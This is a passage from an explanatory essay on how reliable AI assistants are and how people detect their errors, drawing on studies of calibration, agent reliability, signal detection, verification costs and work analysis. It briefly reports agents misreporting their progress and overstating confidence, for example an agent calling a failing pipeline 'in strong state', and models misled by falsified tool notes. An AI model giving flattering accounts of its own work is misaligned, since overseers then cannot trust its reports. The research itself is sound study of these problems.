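However, a lower average does not always leave the user worse off. In their illustration, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user of the first model asks only arithmetic questions and gets only right answers. A user of the second assumes it can do all three and asks as many questions of each kind as the first user asks about arithmetic. Only two-thirds of her answers are right, but she gets twice as many right answers as the first user. If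 a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, she is worse off than the first user only when c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people form expectations of language models, and varied how serious a mistake would be. In an online survey, participants saw a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

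For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's estimate for the other, so the researchers used an algorithm to find pairs that were more likely to lead to revisions. They then trained BERT, an early language model, to predict people's revisions from the text. It predicted that people were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

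Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of what people would expect to score eight models. A model scored well if people would expect it to be right on the questions it got right and wrong on the questions it got wrong. When both kinds of question counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable model, scored best, with 0.569 against 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca. The researchers then weighted wrong answers so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. Under that weighting, GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392). They conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

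The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The best and worst models differed by 0.013 on a sample of only 500 pairs of questions, and GPT-4 was still ahead when users needed to be 90% sure. When mistakes do the most harm, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers. GPT-4's score then means roughly that people would have given it a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The safer conclusion is that people were about equally poor at predicting the errors of all eight models, and that greater capability did not make the errors easier to predict.

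The models are old, and the estimates describe what people expect after seeing a single answer. Someone who has used an assistant for months has seen many more answers, though mostly to the kinds of questions she chose to ask.

### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

A single success rate can be inadequate even if everyone agrees on the tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other safety-critical industries judge reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve measures for AI agents.

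| Dimension | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task | Success or failure; kinds of action; order of actions; time and cost |
| Robustness | Whether it still succeeds when conditions change | Tool failures; new data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence fits its results | Calibration; discrimination between successes and failures; a combined score |
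| Safety | How much harm it does when it goes wrong | Share of tasks with no broken rules; severity of the violations |

Calibration in the table concerns the agent's confidence in its own work, whereas Lee and See's calibration concerns a person's trust.

The first measure, outcome consistency, can distinguish agents that have the same average success rate. Suppose that two agents each succeed 80% of the time. One always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of success on every task. To calculate outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues repeat each task, find its success rate p, compute (2p − 1)² and average the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, because p is 1 or 0 on every task, and the second scores 0.36, because p is 0.8 on every task.

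A user can learn which tasks to do herself instead of giving them to the first agent, but she can't do this with the second because it might fail at any task. If each agent ran a task five times, the first would have an 80% chance of succeeding every time, and the second would have a 33% chance.

Consistency also has drawbacks. For a question with two possible answers, a user could run the second agent five times and take the majority answer. If its errors were independent, this would raise its success rate to 94%, but repetition would not help with the first agent. An agent that failed every task would also have perfect outcome consistency, so the measure means little without the success rate. Small samples also inflate the score. With five attempts at each task, the number Rabanser and colleagues used, the second agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because chance makes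 results on some tasks look more consistent than they are.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier checks had found free of errors. They reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also turned off random sampling in the models that allowed it, but results still varied from run to run. Likely causes include rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

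Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently, with typos or abbreviations. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but this does not establish whether it can warn users about a particular wrong answer.

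The two benchmarks are a narrow sample, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only one agent set-up on each. Developers have since released stronger models. A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, so reliability must eventually catch up if accuracy on the same tasks keeps rising. Until then, higher accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent will repeat its successes.

Rabanser and colleagues publish one overall score, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that caused a catastrophe of maximum severity, 1, in 1% of its tasks would score 0.99. If its overall score was 0.80, adding safety as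 a fourth part would raise it to about 0.85.

Using twelve measures does not solve the problem that Vafa and colleagues identified, because each is still an average over tasks that somebody chose. The difference between the airline tasks and GAIA shows how much that choice matters. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a specified period under specified conditions, which requires agreement on what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues think none of these is well defined yet for AI agents, and they offer their measures as a practical start.

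### A figure for a stated job

Some reliability engineers are more optimistic about the classical approach. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that it remains a usable foundation as long as every claim comes with a definition of failure, the conditions the claim covers and the evidence for it. An acceptable claim might be that a named version of an assistant, with named instructions and sources, cited a real and relevant law in its answers to 97% of 500 questions about English tenancy deposits, as judged by two solicitors. "This assistant is 97% reliable" would not be acceptable because it includes none of these details.

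Such a claim may no longer apply once the system changes, so Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever they change the model, instructions or tools. Retesting is much easier for a company that runs an assistant for one purpose. A landlords' association, for example, could have a solicitor grade the answers to a sample of the questions its members actually send. The resulting figure would describe the members as a group, though, and a member with unusual questions could have a very different experience.

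How reliable an assistant needs to be also depends on how people use it. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent with a 90% success rate might be useful as an assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

Another approach is to state how difficult the tasks are instead of listing them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt them too. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the longest horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025.

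A time horizon avoids some of the problems of a plain average, because adding easy tasks to the test should not by itself lengthen the horizon. It is also a single figure, which makes models easier to compare than a profile of twelve measures does. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of about ten, so users have reason to check the date.

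The time horizon is much less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular reply. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the tasks it completes 99% of the time must be far shorter. Users also cannot tell from the horizon whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each attempt.

In software work, the time a task takes a person is a better guide to how hard it is for an assistant than it is across everything people ask of assistants. A solicitor might need five minutes to find a legal citation and twenty to write a careful email, but the assistant in the example gets 40% of citations wrong and only 2% of emails.

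## Noticing errors that look like correct answers

A solicitor who knows that an assistant gets 40% of its legal citations wrong still has to find out which ones. Errors in classical machines are often easier to spot, because many of their failures look different from normal operation. A failed sensor may trip an alarm, freeze at one value or disagree with the instrument beside it. But a wrong citation has a case name, a year and a court, just like a correct one, and the sentence around it reads equally well.

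People seem to notice mainly the errors that are obvious. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had personally come across a hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement by a language model. More than half of these people recognised it by the poor quality of the content. Someone who finds hallucinations this way can't tell how many well-written ones they missed. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), on AI feedback for statistics exams, distinguishes errors that students could easily spot, such as refusing to accept 0.30 euros in place of 30 cents, from those they would struggle to spot, such as a convincing but wrong explanation of a statistical concept.

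An error can be a single wrong word. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the condition was moderate. The ten physicians in that study mostly liked the summaries, and when they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. Missing information is hard to notice because it leaves no incorrect text in the summary.

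Classical automation also failed silently at times, as the Royal Majesty's chart did when it lost the satellite signal. An alarm that misses a fault gives no warning, just as when there is no fault. Liu and Gao (2026) point out in *Trusting the Tool* that static analysers, which scan program code for faults without running it, miss many real bugs. But the ship's chart stayed wrong, so a single comparison with an independent position late in the voyage would have exposed the whole failure. An assistant may give a wrong citation between two correct ones, and checking either of the correct ones would not reveal the error.

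It is hard to say how often users miss such errors in ordinary use. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled 63% as containing some kind of failure, and found no overt sign of trouble from the user in 79% of those. But some of these users may still have noticed the failure. Most of the conversations had only one question, and some users may have left because the answer was plainly bad. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%.

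Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single questions again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The second result was almost guaranteed, because the users never saw the new answers and could not complain about them. The link between visible failures and software development, the strongest association found, is more informative. Code that will not run is about the closest thing an assistant's output has to an alarm.

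### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer can tell cases that need a response from cases that do not. Suppose that each answer gives a reader some impression that it might be wrong, and she flags it for checking when that impression is strong enough. Her hit rate H is the share of wrong answers that she flags, and her false-alarm rate FA is the share of right answers that she flags. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for two quantities:

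d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart wrong and right answers seem to the reader. The criterion, c, is her threshold for flagging an answer, and a positive c means she is reluctant to flag.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the reader flags 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She flags 13 answers, 4 wrong and 9 right. She accepts the other 87, and 6 of those (6.9%) are wrong. Her d′ is about 1.0 and her c about 0.8.

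Now suppose the assistant improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, and the reader stays just as good at spotting errors.

| Per 1,000 answers | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flags that find an error | 31% | 7.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 6.9% | 1.3% |

The reader is better off with the improved assistant, but more than nine in ten of the answers she flags are now correct. If she stopped checking, the error rate among the answers she accepts would rise only from 1.3% to 2%.

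Suppose a user reviews 100 AI answers, 10 of them wrong, and flags 4 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. She could catch more errors by lowering her threshold for flagging an answer. With about the same sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, she might flag 7 of the wrong answers but also 27 of the right ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes can probably do little more than lower her threshold. To raise her sensitivity, she needs evidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as her own knowledge, a source or a test.

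### What it costs to check

A flag's usefulness depends on what the reader can do next. Some answers are easy to check. A tenant can add up a column of rent payments herself, or search her tenancy agreement for a clause the assistant quoted. For these answers, the classical assumption that somebody can check the result nearly holds, although the tenant has to decide to check, whereas a pilot has the altimeter in view.

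Other answers are definitely right or wrong, but finding out which takes a lot of work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), on the use of AI in research, points out that a model can produce a literature review or an analysis in moments, while checking it, even if it is sound, may mean reading the original sources, reproducing a result or running an experiment. Better models can help with checking, but they may also produce more interconnected material to check and take researchers into fields they know less well. A user reviewing a long log of an agent's actions faces a similar burden.

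Checking can even take longer than doing the work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis by Dartmouth researchers of 146,000 online portal conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. According to C4TBH, the researchers found that editing an AI draft can take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch, because the drafts often contained errors and unnecessary details and failed to ask useful follow-up questions. A physician who already knows what to say gains little from a draft. The tenant has no quick alternative, so a draft that needs an hour's checking might still save her time.

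*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people, 94.7% of whom said they verified some chatbot answers but not all. Only 14 said they always verified them, and 39 said they never did. These are self-reports, and they do not show whether people check the answers that most need it.

### When there is no agreed truth

Suppose a landlord offers to return £600 of a £900 deposit, and the tenant asks an assistant whether to accept. She can check facts in the reply, such as the deadline for making a claim, but she cannot check the recommendation the same way because the best choice depends on how soon she needs the money and how much she dreads a hearing. Essays and party plans also combine facts a user can check with choices that depend on the user's circumstances and preferences.

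Professional work can also lack an agreed truth, and Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that safety engineering does. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. Experienced engineers will break the same system down differently, and nobody can confirm before the system is in use that the analysis covers every hazard.

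This is a problem for the classical idea of reliance, which defines over-reliance as accepting wrong output and under-reliance as rejecting right output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, compares how often people who first disagreed with the AI accept its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers cannot calculate either rate for the tenant's £600 without a correct answer to compare it with.

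Researchers could still measure how much of the AI's recommendation a person adopts, or how far the person moves from a view they recorded beforehand. But neither measure counts mistakes, since a tenant who adopts most of a good letter from the assistant has done nothing wrong. A better sign of trouble might be that the only reason she can give for her choice is that the assistant recommended it, or that she never considered an option it left out.

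Siddique worries mainly about omissions. Engineers who review an AI's list of hazards can check each item and see their progress, while a search for missing hazards has no obvious end. In a theoretical model, Siddique assumes that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on the AI's items. This figure isn't measured, but the mechanism is plausible and resembles the omission errors in classical studies. Siddique recommends that people do their own analysis before they see the AI's.

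Agreement among people using an AI system is a poor measure of whether they are right. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as pacing and the use of examples. When they scored alone, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.50 after they saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the system helps experts judge more consistently. It probably does, but people who move towards the same suggestion will agree more whether the suggestion is good or bad.

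Users can still ask whether advice makes clear how well the evidence supports it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models business data in which two things were correlated but the evidence could not establish that one caused the other. The models withheld a causal judgement in 92 to 100% of trials when the request was academic, but in only 7 to 18% when it was for practical advice. A short follow-up asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in 71 to 100% of cases. The tenant cannot find out whether £600 is the right answer, but she can ask what would have to be true for it to be a good deal.

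### How many errors people find

The experiments on following wrong advice measured what people decided. In other studies, participants have to look for errors, which gives a more direct estimate of the hit rate.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 Americans judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The wrong answers matched the right ones in format and level of detail. For example, a wrong answer might give a study's location as "Alberta, Canada" instead of Scotland. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. The table gives each group's average time and the rates implied by its published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

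| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. Signal detection separates sensitivity, which is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, from the criterion, which reflects how willing they are to accept an answer. By a rough calculation from these rates, sensitivity was similar across the groups, at about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The criterion was about 0.4 with the full article, 0.1 with the paragraphs and 1.2 with the explanation. The explanations seem to have made people much more willing to accept answers without making them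 much worse at telling right from wrong.

That readiness was understandable, because the instructions told participants that "a different AI will check the answer". But the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, so the check had mostly not taken place. The result is a reason to be wary of explanations written to support an answer, but explanations that argue both sides might work differently.

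Irons and colleagues connect their result to the four-stage model. Finding paragraphs automates information acquisition, while an explanation that endorses an answer comes close to automating the decision. Earlier research had found that automating the later stages is riskier. The same pattern appeared here in members of the public using a language model, which is good evidence that at least this part of the theory carries over.

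People with the full article were slower, but they judged lists and summaries more accurately than people with the explanation. They were probably also more accurate than people with the three paragraphs, although that difference could be chance. For short answers such as a location, the kind of support made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Experts also miss many errors. In the teaching study, Dong and colleagues secretly replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points too high or too low on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the good ones, close to the rates for the reader in the invented example. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. These rates may overstate how well experts catch errors, because the researchers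 dropped planted errors that the experts could not have verified from the video.

The experts revised their scores about as rarely after suggestions with planted errors as after good suggestions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad suggestion without acting on it. But ignoring a bad suggestion was usually the right response for these experts because they already had scores of their own, whereas someone who asks an assistant first has no earlier judgement to keep.

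Physicians did no better in a simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions. They sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did too little to correct the errors. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

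Beginners found even fewer errors. A team including Tiffany Li built a statistics chatbot with planted errors and gave 177 learners a textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from the institute where Li works, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. On the affected practice problems they averaged 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to 66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the low scores suggest that most did not notice them. Many did not check an answer unless it conflicted with what they already knew, a rule that is sensible only for someone who already knows the subject.

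We can't infer the effect of expertise from these different rates, because the tasks and errors also differed. Within the chatbot study, the errors did more harm to learners who knew less about statistics, as errors did to inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study. Expertise therefore helps, but it is narrow. One of the teaching videos placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 teaching experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI system flagged it.

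Even experts can overlook errors in their own subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess a model's answers to questions about papers the scientists had written. The scientists readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. A checklist of 20 kinds of error then appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study had no group that looked a second time without the checklist, so some of the gain may have come from the extra look.

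Shorter answers may make errors a little easier to notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners with a less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors of logic, but did not consult other sources more often.

Errors were far more common in most of these studies than they are in many everyday uses of a good assistant. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), nine out of ten items were wrong, partly because a balanced set would have tired the participants. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking, so detection rates in everyday use are probably lower. But the participants had little to lose, and someone with more at stake, such as a tenant facing eviction, may look harder.

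### Replacing the alarm

Since people miss many errors, designers have tried to build in the kind of warning that a broken sensor often gives. For example, an assistant could state how confident it is, which works as an alarm if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. This can work even if the assistant is overconfident. If it claims 95% confidence on tasks where it succeeds 80% of the time and 85% on tasks where it succeeds half the time, a user can learn to treat "85%" as a warning.

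Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they could not, so their stated confidence was somewhat informative. On longer software repairs, only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at predicting success at the end than at the start, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

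Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Confidence matched results best when the agent was asked to look for bugs in its work. *ResearchGym* (2026) suggests a reason for such optimism. One agent on a machine-learning problem reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. Its hopeful statements came after it changed the code or launched a new job, not after it tested whether anything had improved.

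Newer models may be better calibrated. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on single-step tasks decreased from one Claude model to the next, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence was moving closer to their success rates. For now, high stated confidence is still a poor reason to skip checking an answer, though low confidence is a good reason to check one.

A warning on every reply doesn't show which replies are wrong, so it can only make people more suspicious of all of them. In the later study by Li and colleagues, a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the way an assistant expressed uncertainty affected how often people opened links or searched for themselves.

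A citation can make a difficult check easy, as the three paragraphs did in the study by Irons and colleagues, provided that the reader opens it and the passage settles the question. A citation on its own is weak evidence, because a model can invent one or cite a real source that does not support the claim. In the CORA study, citations that seemed to fit often misled even physicians. A system that retrieves the relevant passage from the document and displays it removes the risk of an invented source, but the reader still has to judge what the passage means.

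Automatic tests come closest to a classical alarm. A test runs every time and gives the same result on the same code, but it covers only the rules that somebody has written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions, including one that divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the industry's convention was to use the actual number of days. The code looked sensible to anyone who did not know the convention. AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending largely on whether the rule could be inferred from the code itself. Writing a test for the premium bug would also require knowing the convention.

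A second model could look for errors that no test covers, and it can check things that people would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals noted that the AI had opened the underlying code and found faults there, which human reviewers would not have done.

How much a second model adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the reader. If the reader in the invented example catches 40% of wrong answers and a second model independently catches 40%, together they catch 64%. If both miss the same plausible errors, they may catch little more than 40%. False alarms also increase. If each wrongly flags 10% of right answers, also independently, together they flag 19%.

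Models also make some of the same mistakes as human reviewers. In an older test, *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model found only one of ten planted errors in publication dates and cited page numbers in support of data that the researchers had deliberately swapped. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had much newer Claude models review plausible but wrong code changes. At one setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, although it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour in question. A user who saw only the verdict would have missed the warning.

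Liu and Gao tested whether models check the evidence that other tools give them. They asked models to find security flaws in C and C++ code and gave them notes from a static analyser, some of which had been falsified. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. The missed flaws resemble the omission errors of human operators.

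Telling the models to treat the assurances as unproven claims seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new examples. Adding a separate step in which the model compared each note with the code before giving a verdict did help. It raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. Another model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. Instructions had also failed to prevent automation bias in people, so whether people or models do the checking, designers may do better to make the comparison a separate task than to ask for more scepticism.

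## Analysing the work when the task has no boundary

To make checking a separate step, a designer has to know where it belongs in the work. Designers of classical systems learned this by analysing the work before they built the machine. Their methods assume that someone can say where the work begins and ends, which is hard to do when an assistant accepts any request.

Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into steps, breaks those into smaller steps, and adds a plan at each level for their order. For a hospital pharmacist dispensing a prescription, the steps might be to check the prescription, pick the medicine, label it and have a colleague check it. The plan is to do these in order, but to phone the ward before going on if the prescription looks wrong.

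In *Developing healthcare process models*, Lim, Anderson and colleagues interviewed nine ward pharmacists and tried to model their work this way. The method worked for the first few levels, but it was of limited use because the pharmacists worked so differently, even though they did the same job in the same hospital. They wanted researchers to use methods that describe the whole system, such as cognitive work analysis.

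### Describing limits instead of steps

Jens Rasmussen and colleagues set out cognitive work analysis in a 1994 book, and Kim Vicente developed it further in a 1999 book. The method describes the constraints on the work and leaves people free to find their own way within them. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005), in *Work Domain Analysis*, illustrate this with the example of a home. An analyst who watches a family come and go will record that they enter by the front door, but may never see anyone climb through a window after forgetting the keys. An analyst who records where the doors and windows are has covered both. Naikar and colleagues call the second description event-independent, because it holds whatever happens.

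The analysis has five phases. The pharmacy examples here are invented.

| Phase | What the analyst works out | Example from a hospital pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Purposes, priorities, functions and physical resources | What the pharmacy is for and what it has to work with |
| Control task analysis | What people have to do, and in which situations | Deciding whether to hold back a doubtful prescription, by day or at night |
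| Strategies analysis | The different ways of doing it | Looking up the dose, or phoning the prescriber |
| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | Who does what | Which checks a technician can do |
| Worker competencies analysis | What people need to know and be able to do | Knowing which doses depend on kidney function |

### A hospital pharmacy and a chatbot

The first phase produces an abstraction hierarchy, which usually has five levels, from purposes at the top to physical objects at the bottom. The levels above an entry show why it is there, and the levels below show how people can achieve it. The table gives a short hierarchy for a hospital pharmacy and an attempt at one for a general chatbot.

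| Level | Hospital pharmacy | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes (what the system is for, and the outside rules on it) | Supply patients with the right medicines, within the law | Help with whatever users ask, within the company's rules |
| Values and priority measures (how to judge progress) | Few errors, few late doses, spending within budget | Accuracy in legal advice, surprise in a story, comfort after a bereavement |
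| Purpose-related functions (the general work to be done) | Checking prescriptions, dispensing, managing stock, advising wards | Drafting, explaining, translating, coding and so on |
| Object-related processes (what the objects can do) | Cooling, locked storage, scanning, displaying allergies | Generating text, searching the web, storing notes |
| Physical objects | Fridges, cupboards, scanners, computers | Phones, servers |

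If the pharmacy's fridge fails overnight and nobody has written a procedure for it, the pharmacist can reason up the hierarchy: the fridge cools insulin, the pharmacy needs cold insulin to dispense, and patients need their doses on time. Then she can go back down and look for something else that cools, such as a fridge on a ward. She can also use the hierarchy to see trade-offs. For example, throwing the insulin away would avoid the risk of dispensing spoiled insulin, but it would cost money and perhaps delay doses.

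The bottom two levels are easy to fill in for the chatbot. The third, purpose-related functions, is harder because the list has no natural end. Broad categories do not solve this. Naikar and colleagues say the levels should hold categories rather than instances, so that "cooking" covers boiling pasta and baking a cake. That works because all cooking in a home serves much the same ends and uses the same few appliances. "Drafting" covers a wedding speech and an appeal against eviction, which have different ends, need different information and cause very different harm if done badly.

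There is then nothing definite to measure at the second level. People who share a home also have conflicting priorities, such as saving money and saving time, but they have to settle them together. With a chatbot, the conflicting priorities come from different users, or from one user on different days.

At the top level, "whatever users ask" rules out almost nothing. Anthropic's usage policies exclude some requests to its assistant, Claude, but few that people actually make. Before Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed Claude conversations in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the company removed the ones that broke those policies, which were fewer than 5%.

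Naikar and colleagues pointed out this limit long before such chatbots existed. Following Rasmussen's 1994 book, they place work systems on a scale, with process plants at one end, where the laws of nature largely determine behaviour, and hospitals in the middle. Information systems for the general public, such as websites, are at the other end because each user defines the problem at the time of use. Naikar and colleagues say a hierarchy for these systems is "very difficult, if not impossible" to construct except in very general terms.

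Although the method was designed for unanticipated events, it fails here because it relies on purposes and resources staying largely the same while events change. When a fridge breaks in a pharmacy the analyst has studied, the pharmacy's purposes and most of its resources are unchanged. A user who goes from a recipe to a rent dispute changes the purposes, the priorities and most of the useful resources, so little of what the analyst recorded about the recipe helps with the dispute.

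The boundary does not have to be sharp. Naikar and colleagues discuss an analysis of a naval system whose boundary is so hard to define that the analysts recommended making the study as broad as possible. Naikar and colleagues also advise grouping things that strongly affect one another within the same boundary. Moving a bed, for example, affects the rest of the bedroom more than the kitchen. The recipe and the rent dispute barely affect each other, unless the assistant's memory carries information from one to the other.

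### Starting from the user's work

Analysts can get around the problem by analysing the pharmacy and treating the assistant as another object in it, like the fridge or the reference books. Kovesdi (2023) points out in *A Review of Sociotechnical Approaches for Nuclear Power Plant Modernization* that cognitive work analysis does not depend on any particular technology, so analysts can use it to compare different ways of dividing functions between people and machines.

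Adding the assistant would change little in the pharmacy's hierarchy. The assistant joins the physical objects, and the level above lists its capabilities, such as answering questions about medicines, and its limitations. The links to higher levels show which errors matter. A wrong answer about a drug interaction affects prescription checking and therefore patient safety, while a clumsy sentence in a staff notice affects almost nothing.

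The analysis also includes the assistant's surroundings. According to *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), models of how people interact with automation tend to assume one person and one machine, although complex work involves several teams and many tools. Lichtner et al. found in *Pharmacy Interweaving Safety Within Hospital Health Information Technology* that poorly integrated computer systems were an issue for hospital pharmacy staff. An assistant that can read only one such system may miss an allergy recorded in another, and an analyst who looked only at the pharmacist and the chat window could overlook that risk.

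The assistant's own entry is the weak point of the analysis. Naikar and colleagues can describe a dishwasher by its water flow, detergent and choice of cycles. An analyst cannot list everything an assistant can do, but she needs to list only the abilities that matter in the pharmacy. She would have to test those and retest them after updates.

The approach could work for tenants too. Naikar and colleagues' sample hierarchy for a home includes shelter and residential laws at the top and administration among the functions, so a dispute over a deposit fits within it. No tenant will do a work domain analysis before asking a question, but a housing charity could analyse renting once for all of them.

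Each organisation could also analyse its own deployment, meaning a particular assistant with its instructions, tools and users. Usage figures suggest this is necessary even when two products run on the same model. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. Among sessions on Anthropic's Sonnet models, users also left more decisions to the AI in Claude Code than in chat. An analysis of the chat product would therefore put human checks at points that do not exist in Claude Code.

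Analysing every deployment would take a lot of work. The method that Naikar and colleagues propose has nine steps, from establishing the purpose of the analysis to validating the result, and they developed it on large defence projects. They accept that analysts with little time may do only some of the steps. A hospital could justify the work for its pharmacy, but a public chatbot is also a deployment, and analysing it raises the original problem that the task has no boundary.

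### Building the list from what people ask

Developers can also see what people ask for, so they could sort the requests and treat the result as a task list. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to label 249,834 Claude conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026, and grouped the requests into 185 clusters.

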